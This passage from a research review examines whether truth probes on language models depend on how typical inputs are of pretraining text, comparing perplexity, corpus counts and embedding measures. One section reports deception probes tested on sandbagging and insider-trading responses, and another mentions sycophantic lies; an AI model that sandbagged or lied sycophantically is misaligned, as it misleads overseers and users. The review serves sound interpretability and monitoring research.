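*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) finds a similar problem with renamed variables. It tests *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool that uses infini-gram to trace a model's output to its training data. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on 7-token snippets but much worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each renamed variable interrupts the exact match, and longer snippets contain more renamed variables.

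*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds while allowing for substituted, added and missing words. It represents words as vectors and accepts phrases whose words are similar enough to those in the query. In one of the paper's examples, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of 0.62. Such matches are useful for finding text on the same subject, but a researcher studying truth would not want to count a sentence about a bronze medal as support for one about a gold medal. The search also preserves word order, so it misses paraphrases that rearrange the sentence.

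Merullo and colleagues instead counted how often two terms occur together. Almost any English statement of the fact will contain "Lyon" and "France", so paraphrase matters much less. But this count measures coverage of the fact, not the wording, so it stays the same if a researcher garbles the statement's word order. The 6-gram count is therefore better for studies of typos and word order, and the count of paired terms is better for studies of factual knowledge.

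### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a text. Developers usually train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The standard measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

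A test example's similarity to a corpus depends on how the researcher combines its similarities to millions of individual documents. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared test examples with every document in the Pile and C4 and combined the similarities in two ways. Maximum cosine similarity uses only the closest document, so one leaked copy of a test question is enough to give a score of 1. The mean over the 1,000 closest documents is high only when many documents are similar to the example. The two scores correlated at 0.95, so the choice made little difference in that study. Comparing a single example with the Pile took 90 seconds even on a distributed system.

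Averaging over the whole corpus is a different matter. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, estimated the density of training text around a query q as

density(q) = (1/n) Σ K(xᵢ, q),

where x₁, …, x_n are the embeddings of the training passages and K is a function that shrinks as the distance grows. They cut the Pile into about 3.5 billion passages of 50 words and measured the perplexity of Pythia 6.9B on a random sample of them. When they computed density from the 1,000 nearest passages, denser regions had lower perplexity, as expected. With a random sample of the corpus in place of the neighbours, the trend was slightly in the opposite direction. They suggest that a passage that is fairly close to a random collection of texts is close to nothing in particular. For a typicality score, then, it is better to use near neighbours than an average over everything.

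MAUVE compares two collections of text by treating each as a distribution over the embedding space and measuring how much the two overlap. Two collections are near each other if they contain similar kinds of text in similar proportions. A dataset of only sentences about cities would score badly against the Pile, however ordinary each sentence was, because the Pile contains so much else. MAUVE gives one number per dataset, so it can't serve as a covariate for individual inputs.

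Mahalanobis distance can use the activations of the model under study instead of a separate embedding model. The researcher runs the model on a reference sample of pretraining text and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations at one layer. For an input x with activation vector h(x), the distance is

D(x) = √( (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) ).

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. An input 1 unit from the mean has a distance of 0.1 if it differs along the first direction and 10 if it differs along the second. An input is near if its activations are within the usual spread around the mean.

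Pretraining text forms separate clusters, such as English prose, French prose and computer code, but this distance treats it as a single cloud around one centre. An input that falls between the clusters may therefore be closer to the mean than any real text is. Estimating Σ for a layer with 4,096 activations also requires more than 4,096 reference texts before the matrix can be inverted, unless the researcher simplifies it. Like perplexity, the distance may also be a mediator, since it is computed from the same activations that a probe reads.

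The embedding model determines which differences the distance can detect. A model trained to match meanings should give a sentence and its misspelled version similar vectors, and a multilingual one should do the same for a sentence and its translation. Such a model is useful for measuring whether a topic is well covered but poorly suited to studying typos.

High similarity doesn't guarantee shared content either. Spiesberger and colleagues checked pairs of test questions and training items and found that only 60–85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 posed the same problem.

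Bigger or more specialized embedding models are not obviously better for this purpose. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tests how well similarity in an embedding space matches similarity in pretraining loss, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Averaging a text's token embeddings was competitive with more sophisticated models. In small-scale experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no significant difference between a standard embedding model and the language model's own internal states. They warn that passage length may be critical. A 50-word passage and a 5,000-word document can give quite different neighbours for the same statement.

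### Whether the measures agree

Haller and colleagues compared perplexity with corpus counts on different versions of a dataset of true and false statements, such as one with typos and one with reversed clauses. Across these versions, the average perplexity under OLMo 7B Instruct had a correlation of −0.69 with the log-average 6-gram count in Dolma, so versions with lower counts tended to have higher perplexity.

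That is decent support for using perplexity, but the reported degrees of freedom imply only twelve data points. A standard 95% confidence interval for twelve independent points runs from about −0.91 to −0.19. Several of these points are the same change at different strengths, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. The correlation is also between dataset averages, so it doesn't show that perplexity would rank individual statements in the same order as counts would.

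The MMLU scores allow a second check, with unaltered questions and a different model. Across the 57 subjects, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.59 between the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and the log-average count, or −0.75 without "global facts" and "moral scenarios". Question length probably explains some of this correlation, because the subjects with the longest questions, such as history and law, have low perplexity, and a longer question has more chances to include a very common phrase.

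Yauney and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in 2023. They first held the task fixed and changed the language. In one test, Pythia-6.9B classified forum posts as being about either bicycles or theoretical computer science. The model was most accurate in English, the language most similar to the Pile. Accuracy also tended to fall as they translated more of each post, at least for languages in the Latin alphabet.

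They then compared different tasks, using the multiple-choice part of BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tests for language models. None of the six similarity measures correlated significantly with accuracy for any of the three models, and the measures didn't agree with one another. The table shows the correlations for the Pile. KL-divergence measures how much two collections of text differ in their word frequencies.

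| Measures compared | Expected sign | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL-divergence and MAUVE | Negative | −0.41 |
| KL-divergence and maximum cosine similarity | Negative | −0.34 |
| KL-divergence and perplexity | Positive | −0.11 |
| MAUVE and maximum cosine similarity | Positive | −0.38 |
| MAUVE and perplexity | Negative | 0.28 |
| Maximum cosine similarity and perplexity | Negative | −0.55 |

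Half of the correlations between these measures have the wrong sign. That would be surprising, even in a small sample, if the measures were all good estimates of the same quantity.

Yauney and colleagues had a small sample, about 16 tasks judging by their p-values. Because they ran 30 tests of similarity against accuracy, they set a strict threshold of p < 0.0017, which with 16 tasks requires a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude. The instruction-tuned model Flan-T5 XL had a correlation of −0.67 between KL-divergence and accuracy, which narrowly missed the threshold. Haller and colleagues' correlation of −0.69 would have missed it too, so the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

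The studies also compared different things. Versions of one set of statements differ mainly in the typos or other changes that researchers made, so perplexity and counts move together. BIG-bench tasks differ in subject, format, length, repetitiveness and difficulty at once. Each measure responds to a different mixture of these, so there is no reason to expect them to rank the tasks in the same order. Yauney and colleagues show how difficulty can outweigh similarity. When they kept the same forum posts but asked whether each one was written before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance, although the text's similarity to the Pile was almost unchanged.

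Even among versions of a single statement, some changes should affect the measures differently. The table gives the effects expected from how each measure works, except for the perplexity entries for typos and translation, which come from Haller and colleagues' data.

| Change to the text | Perplexity | 6-gram count | Similarity to nearest documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | Rises | Falls sharply | Changes little |
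| Translation from English into French | Stays about the same | Falls in a mostly English corpus | Depends on whether the embedding model is multilingual |
| Repeating the statement in one prompt | Falls | Stays about the same | Changes little |
| Replacing a famous name with an obscure one | Rises | Falls for the runs that include the name | May change little |

Translation is the important case for interpretability because it made Haller and colleagues' truth probes perform worse without raising perplexity. If typicality is measured by perplexity, it doesn't explain the damage. But the translated statements may have been very atypical by their counts in an English corpus, so typicality could explain the damage under that measure. The choice of measure can therefore change the interpretation of a result, even when the measures agree on average.

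Later tests have qualified the 2023 conclusion but not overturned it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Yauney and colleagues, and used much shorter passages. Density predicted perplexity for random passages from the Pile and for questions from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions, though the effect was small. It had no detectable effect for MMLU questions (p = .95). They also added paraphrases of 1,000 MMLU questions to the data used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, which raised the measured density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them. This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the correlations.

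*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) counted pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, in the pretraining corpus. For models above 410 million parameters, performance on translation, trivia, MMLU and school mathematics generally rose with the number of these pairs. Task-specific counts may predict performance when general similarity does not, an idea supported by Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Training on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Training on the texts with the most similar embeddings, excluding versions of the problems, barely changed accuracy.

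Agreement between perplexity and simple counts may also decline as models improve. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the next-word probabilities of Pythia models with scores based on 5-grams in Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Larger models presumably make better use of long contexts and of related text that is worded differently, so they can predict some phrases well even when those phrases are uncommon. Their perplexity may therefore reflect coverage in a broad sense more closely, but exact phrase counts less closely. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated Yauney and colleagues' comparison of measures on a current one.

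### Models with closed training data

When a model's training data is unpublished, researchers can use a public corpus instead. Most developers rely heavily on web text, and the Common Crawl releases that Xu and colleagues indexed probably overlap with much of that text. The MMLU figures above suggest that this can work to some extent, because Llama's perplexity tracked counts in a public corpus even though Meta has not released the model's training data.

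A high count in a large web archive is good evidence that a model saw similar text, although filtering will have kept some of the archive's pages out of the training data. A low count is weaker evidence that the model did not see such text, since the developer may have bought books, generated synthetic text or used web pages from other years. Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-2 and the original LLaMA were not trained on the exact versions of the corpora usually associated with them.

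Embedding distance also needs a substitute corpus, and researchers usually embed only a sample of it because embedding trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 1% of OLMo 3's pretraining data along with all of its post-training data, which took about two days on eight high-end processors. A 1% sample will miss a single matching document 99% of the time, so maximum similarity is unreliable. A topic with 100,000 relevant documents will still have about 1,000 in the sample, so a mean over neighbours can show whether the topic is well covered.

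Perplexity can still be computed for any model that reveals its token probabilities. If a commercial service hides them, a researcher has to score the text with another model, and the result then reflects that model's training data, as *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024) points out. When the weights are public, a researcher can also use Merullo and colleagues' method of predicting a term's frequency from the model's internal structure.

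The safest plan for a study of a closed model is to repeat the experiment on an open one, such as OLMo. The researcher can then compute perplexity, 6-gram counts and counts of paired terms for the test statements and check whether the three measures rank the statements similarly. If they do, perplexity is a reasonable substitute for the counts when studying the closed model. Otherwise, the researcher needs to decide whether the hypothesis is about familiar wording or familiar facts before choosing a measure.

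## How probe accuracy changes as inputs become less typical

Haller and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether truth probes depend on typicality. They altered true and false statements and measured how far AUC fell as perplexity rose.

Haller and colleagues used four datasets. The simplest is True-False, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's collection of short statements on six topics such as cities and animals. The other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA (which requires some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (which concerns common misconceptions), consist of questions. Haller's team joined each question to one of its candidate answers, so an item is true only if its answer is right.

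They altered each dataset in five ways:

- Typos: one to five random character edits.
- Punctuation noise: a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Negation, which reverses the truth value of each statement.
- Machine translation into French and Spanish.

The study used three methods to separate true statements from false ones. Two are probes on the activations at a statement's last token, one linear and one a small neural network (the non-linear probe). The third, P(True), uses the model's own answer. The prompt contains six worked examples and a question about whether the statement is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "correct" relative to "incorrect".

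Haller and colleagues retrained the probes for each altered dataset, more than 2,000 in total. They plotted each version of a dataset as one point on a graph of AUC against average perplexity, then fitted a line through the points. A steep downward slope means that AUC falls quickly as perplexity rises.

### The measured decline

With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. The non-linear probe's starting AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four datasets. Its AUC tended to fall as perplexity rose, with a negative slope in 38 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four datasets. The two exceptions are the Gemma-3 models on MMLU.

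| Model | Non-linear, True-False | Linear, True-False | P(True), True-False | Non-linear, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.20 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.66 |
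| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −5.30 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the linear and non-linear True-False slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, which differ by only 0.03. For the same model, the non-linear slope was −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −0.46 on TruthfulQA.

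Llama 3.1 70B has the steepest non-linear slope on True-False, and Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust, but the evidence for this is weak. The 3B and 8B Llama models have nearly the same slope, so the trend depends on a single large model, and the much smaller OLMo 7B Base has a slope almost as steep as the 70B model's. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of the comparison because its AUC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. But its non-linear slope is steeper than those of the 3B and 8B models, so including it would have weakened the trend.

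By contrast, the slope for P(True) gets flatter as the Llama models grow from 3B to 70B, and for the 70B model it is about a quarter of the non-linear probe's. When asked directly, the largest model still told true statements from false ones fairly well on text where the probe was failing. The model computes its answer from its activations, so the information must have been available somewhere in them. The probe may have missed it because it reads the last token of the statement, before anything requires the model to judge whether the statement is true, while P(True) lets the model process the question as well.

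Haller and colleagues also repeated the MMLU test using only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in their original wording. AUC was higher on this subset but fell at a similar rate, with a non-linear slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. They conclude that a correct benchmark answer does not imply a robust representation. However, the test doesn't show whether the model could still answer the questions after the text was altered, so it can't establish that the representation failed while the model still knew the answers.

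### Results that perplexity does not explain

Translating the inputs into French greatly reduced probe accuracy without raising perplexity. The inputs' low counts in a mostly English corpus could explain the drop, but the model may also know fewer facts in French, or the translation software may have changed some of them.

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against both of these. It used professional translations of TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Models were most truthful in English and least in Basque, but the differences were smaller than expected, and machine translation was a workable substitute for professional translation. If the same is true of the models that Haller and colleagues tested, the drop in AUC would reflect what a last-token probe can detect more than what the model represents. Nobody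 seems to have run both tests on the same models and statements.

Negation also left perplexity unchanged. It lowered the AUC of P(True) but did not reduce the performance of the two activation probes. A model may therefore represent the truth of a negated statement in a way a probe can detect and still have trouble answering a question about it.

In the third awkward result, Haller and colleagues found no advantage for MMLU subjects with low perplexity, which should have the flattest slopes if pretraining coverage makes representations robust. Across their published figures for the 57 subjects, perplexity and slope have a correlation of about 0.56, so subjects with higher perplexity tended to lose AUC more slowly. For example, US history has a low average perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80, while moral disputes has a perplexity of 21.0 and a slope of −0.44. Haller and colleagues infer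 that adding more pretraining data may do little to improve robustness.

That inference is doubtful, because the slope may depend on the starting perplexity. Suppose typos double the perplexity of every subject and lower every AUC by 0.1. A subject that starts at a perplexity of 6 loses 0.1 over 6 units, and one that starts at 20 loses 0.1 over 20, so the first slope is more than three times as steep for the same drop in AUC. Regressing on the logarithm of perplexity would avoid this problem, because the slope would then be the loss per doubling.

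Starting AUC also affects the slope. Eight subjects, mostly in mathematics and physical science, began with an AUC of 0.61 or lower. Their average slope is −0.39, compared with −0.86 for the other 49. They look robust mainly because the probe could barely separate their true and false items to begin with.

### Problems with the slopes

Haller and colleagues describe their slopes as standardized. Standardizing both variables in a regression with one predictor makes the slope equal to their correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1. Several of the published slopes are far outside that range, including −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, so they must be in some other unit.

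The ranking of models depends on that unit. Suppose noise lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.75 in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 120 in one and from 10 to 50 in the other. The second model's slope is 2.5 times as steep per unit of perplexity, although both lose the same accuracy. A large model that handles typos well will tend to have a narrow range of perplexity, and it will look brittle for that reason alone unless the scaling corrects for it. The safest comparisons are between methods on the same model and dataset, like the one between P(True) and the probes above, because the perplexities are the same.

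A flat slope can also have causes other than robustness. For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe's slope is zero to two decimal places on all four datasets, with a standard error of zero. It would be surprising if five typos in a short sentence made no difference. The slope would also be flat if the probe had never learned to separate the statements, or if the model's perplexity varied over an enormous range. Calling Gemma robust therefore also requires a high starting AUC and a small absolute drop in AUC.

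Comparisons between datasets have a similar weakness. The MMLU results in the table use 11 of the 57 subjects, chosen as a representative subset. The subset includes European, US and world history, which are three of the four subjects with the steepest slopes and have questions averaging more than 200 words. Including them probably partly explains why MMLU seems so much more fragile than the other datasets.

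The appendix repeats the analysis on OLMo 7B Instruct with 6-gram counts in place of perplexity. AUC again fell as the text became less typical, which supports the main result. But the appendix describes the decline as more pronounced than with perplexity, which seems to be a mistake. The slopes with counts are 0.91 for the non-linear probe and 0.36 for P(True) (positive because higher counts mean more typical text). The perplexity slopes quoted for comparison, −0.46 and −0.64, are the ones the main text gives for Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo's perplexity slopes are −1.37 and −0.54, both steeper than the slopes with counts.

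As in the earlier comparison of perplexity with corpus counts, each line is fitted to only a few points. Most of the points come from adding different amounts of typos or punctuation noise to the same statements, so the slopes mainly describe character noise. Because each point is an average over a whole dataset, the analysis can't show that the probe misjudged the statements with high perplexity. The errors in a noisy dataset could be spread evenly over its typical and untypical statements. Scoring each statement separately would settle this, and the data must already exist, since the averages were computed from it.

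### Unfamiliar text and unreadable text

A bigger problem is that typos make a statement harder to read as well as less like pretraining text. If a typo turns "Lyon" into "Lqxn", the model may fail to judge the statement because the input no longer identifies the city. Even a perfectly robust representation of truth couldn't restore that missing information.

Random character edits can often damage names in short statements. "The city of Lyon is in France" has 29 characters, ten of them in the two names. If five edits fall on random characters, the chance that at least one hits a name is 1 − (19/29)⁵, or about 88%. Many damaged names are still recognizable, but some edits change what the statement claims. Changing one letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", which may make the label "true" wrong.

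Even a moderate number of unreadable statements would have a visible effect. Suppose a fifth of the statements become unreadable and the probe gives them scores that are unrelated to their truth but spread like the scores of the others. The overall AUC is then

A − u(A − 0.5),

where A is the AUC on readable statements and u is the unreadable share. With A = 0.96 and u = 0.2, it falls to about 0.87, although nothing has changed for the statements that the model can still read.

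Haller and colleagues say their alterations preserve meaning, but they do not report checking whether people or models could still understand the altered text. They acknowledge that the alterations are artificial and that uncommon paraphrases would be more natural, though hard to generate automatically.

A researcher could separate the effect of unfamiliar spelling from that of illegibility by testing whether the model recovers the damaged words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) compares 100 inputs with typos where Gemma 2 models still predicted the correct word with 100 where they did not. In the successful cases, more of the neurons that respond to typos were active in the early-middle layers. Models evidently repair some typos internally. If probe AUC also fell on statements whose words the model had recovered, unfamiliar spelling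 would be a much better explanation than illegibility.

Another option, which nobody seems to have tried yet, is to compare common misspellings with rare ones. "Teh" and "hte" are about equally easy for a person to read, but "teh" is far more common on the web. A difference in probe AUC between two sets matched this way would be hard to attribute to legibility.

### Retrained and transferred probes

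A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still separate true statements from false ones, because the separation may lie along a different direction from the one the probe uses. Training a new probe on the new data shows whether that has happened.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B's responses in role-playing scenarios. They tested it on three other sets of responses, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), then trained new probes on those sets for comparison.

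| Test data | AUC of the role-play probe | AUC of a probe trained on the same kind of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column shows that the model's activations separate honest responses from deceptive ones quite well in the sandbagging case, although the first column alone would suggest that the model has almost no general representation of deception there. Yoo and Skapars also found small sets of directions (8 to 15 on average) within which a probe trained only on role-play data performed nearly as well as the target-trained probe on the two harder datasets. They needed labelled target data to choose the directions, so this shows that a transferable probe exists, but not that one could find it in advance.

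Most well-known failures of truth probes occur when they are applied to data unlike their training data. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, review several, including Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that Azaria and Mitchell's probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy when the statements contained negations. They also trained probes on seven question sets to predict whether a model had answered correctly. These probes transferred fairly well between sets of general factual questions but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight probes, finds that one trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on chats.

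None of these results shows that probes fail on text far from pretraining data. The studies didn't measure typicality, and school mathematics and chats are common in the data developers use. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes, which avoids the mismatch between training and test data, so their result is better evidence about representations.

The test is still not conclusive. It used the layer that worked best for each probe on the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones. If a model needs several extra layers to work out a misspelled word, the separation between true and false may appear later than the probed layer. The choice of token may matter too. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports that a typo disturbs the activations most at the typo itself and much less some tokens later. In a ten-token statement, the last token is never far from a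 typo. Repeating the test with the layer chosen separately for each altered dataset, and with a few neutral tokens after the statement, would show how much of the decline comes from reading the activations at the wrong layer or token.

### More varied training data

Some researchers respond to the transfer failures by training probes on more varied data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that a linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on held-out TruthfulQA items but 54% of the time on eight other datasets, barely better than guessing. Training probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task raised accuracy on the same eight datasets to about 70%, even though those eight came from other kinds of task. Variety mattered much more than volume, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

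A probe also trained on the test datasets' training examples reached 79%, so varied data closed much but not all of the gap. These experiments used LLaMA-2 7B. With Mistral 7B, the better of the two probe types reached 77% on unfamiliar tasks.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected false statements. But a single probe trained on all of these domains did well on each.

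Azizian and colleagues found that training on mixtures of tasks did not solve the problem, which seems to contradict this, but the difference is largely in what the mixtures contained. Accuracy dropped substantially when they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, but a probe whose training mixture included the test task was only slightly worse than one trained on that task alone. Both groups therefore agree that one linear probe can cover many domains if it is trained on examples from each. They disagree more about how to describe this. Azizian and colleagues emphasize that the directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, as measured by cosine similarity, while Ying and colleagues found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer because it gives weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. After adjusting for that variation, they found that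 similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer performance, up from 56%.

Training on varied data is a good way to address transfer failures, but it doesn't address the result from Haller and colleagues, because their probes were already trained on statements with the same kind of damage as the test statements. Adding clean sentences or other tasks might help a little if the probes had too little training data, but it can't restore information missing from the activations. For a probe meant for real use, the obvious step is to include misspelled and oddly worded examples in the training set and report AUC separately for clean and noisy inputs.

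### Familiarity and the stability of beliefs

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, varied familiarity without damaging any text. They tested whether 21 models still accepted true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings after other statements, which were neither true nor false, were treated as true. Some of these other statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

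In the behavioural test, the model read 100 statements, either from fiction or with invented names, before the question. A retraction is a true statement that the model accepted before but no longer calls true. The unfamiliar statements, those with invented names, caused more retractions than fiction did. For cities, the median retraction rate was 51% or 53% with invented names, depending on how the researchers generated them, and 27% with fiction. For word meanings, it was 49% or 67% with invented names and 34% with fiction.

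For the probe test, Dies and colleagues retrained a truth probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Retraction rates stayed below 8% in every domain, and below 2% for cities. In this test, the model processes each statement on its own, so its activations are identical in every condition and only the probe's labels change. The low rates therefore show that relabelling hardly moves the boundary around true statements. The test doesn't measure what happens inside the model when it reads 100 strange sentences first, so it can't establish that the models' internal beliefs held firm while their answers changed.

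The study varies the familiarity of the surrounding statements, not of the statements under test, so it doesn't test whether beliefs about unfamiliar things are less stable. The closest evidence comes from an exploratory analysis in which Dies and colleagues used a language model to help find themes among the retracted statements. Rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard", appeared among those statements for 15 of the 21 models. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe familiarity directly. They inferred it from how they had built the statements and checked it with token probabilities, and it may be confounded with other differences between fiction and invented words.

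*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) introduces a stability score for individual beliefs. The researchers use probes to estimate the probability a model assigns to a statement given each of the other statements it doesn't reject. A belief's stability is the share of those other statements that leave its probability above a threshold. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more under repeated challenges from a user than more stable beliefs held with similar confidence. The score doesn't include typicality, but because it applies to single statements, researchers could compare it with corpus counts for the same facts. This would directly test whether a model's beliefs are harder to dislodge when they concern facts that appear often in the corpus.

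## Probes that detect typicality instead of the intended concept

Truth probes work on a limited range of inputs, since their AUC falls on altered statements. Confounding is a more basic problem, because a probe that detects typicality may not be detecting truth on any input.

Suppose a dataset has 500 true statements, 400 of them typical, and 500 false statements, 100 of them typical. A probe that detects only typicality classifies every typical statement as true and every atypical one as false.

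| Band | True | False | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | 400 | 100 | 80% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Untypical | 100 | 400 | 80% | 50% | 0.5 |
| All statements | 500 | 500 | 80% | 80% | 0.8 |

In the typical band, the probe answers "true" every time and is right 80% of the time only because 80% of those statements are true. A researcher who stratified by typicality and reported accuracy would see 80% in both bands and might conclude that typicality made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones, is 50% in both bands. AUC is 0.5 because the probe gives every statement in a band the same score. Stratified results for a probe should therefore use one of these two measures.

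Real typicality scores also vary within a band, so wide bands can hide confounding. If the true statements in a band are still somewhat more typical than the false ones, a typicality detector will keep an AUC above 0.5. Bands with few examples of one label also give noisy results. With 400 true statements and 100 false ones, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the test could easily miss a weak but real truth signal.

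A more direct approach is to build inputs on which truth and typicality disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about a different confounder, the answer that a model's instructions prescribe. A probe trained only where the model follows its instructions can't distinguish that answer from the truth, but it will still pass validation on more examples of the same kind. Training on mixed contexts, where the two differed, recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.000 in the main experiment.

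### Truth and probable text

Marks and Tegmark trained pure probability detectors on their "likely" dataset, which contains 10,000 nonfactual passages that LLaMA-13B generated, each ending with either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes were accurate on the Spanish vocabulary statements, where truth and probability are strongly correlated, but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where the correlation is negative. For negated vocabulary statements the correlation is −.89, so a probability detector misclassifies most of them. Adding negated city statements to a truth probe's training data improved its accuracy mainly on the negated vocabulary statements. This is good evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

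The result of the negation test may depend on the layer. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false city statements separate in one direction and their negations separate in the opposite direction. A feature like "close association" between a city and a country would produce this pattern, because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". The two directions become perpendicular in later layers and eventually align. Researchers should therefore run the test at the layer the probe uses.

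The evidence from interventions is weaker. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations to make the model treat false statements as true, and subtracted them to do the reverse. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for a genuine statement of the other kind). These are the results for LLaMA-2-70B with directions computed from differences in mean activations:

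| Training data for the direction | False to true | True to false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Likely" | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Although the "likely" direction came from text with no facts in it, it was better than the direction from cities at making false statements seem true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test data may explain this. They ran all the interventions on the Spanish vocabulary statements, where truth and probability nearly coincide. Running them on the negated statements would be a much better test.

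A model could plausibly have a reason to learn truth separately from probability. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that tracking truth helps a model predict text if true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A one-layer toy model trained on such data first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false along a line. On this account, the model may partly be tracking the kind of document it is processing, which could be related to typicality.

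The LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* uses TruthfulQA for a similar check because many of the dataset's false answers are common misconceptions that sound likely. The post covers about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, and 94.6% of those that transferred well to other datasets measured more than likelihood by this test. But neither TruthfulQA nor negation fully separates truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", and commonly believed claims probably appear more often in pretraining text.

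The same difficulty arises for claims that people believed in the past. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief when applied to such claims. However, the direction separating an era's false beliefs from other false claims was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that the probes were not simply responding to historical plausibility.

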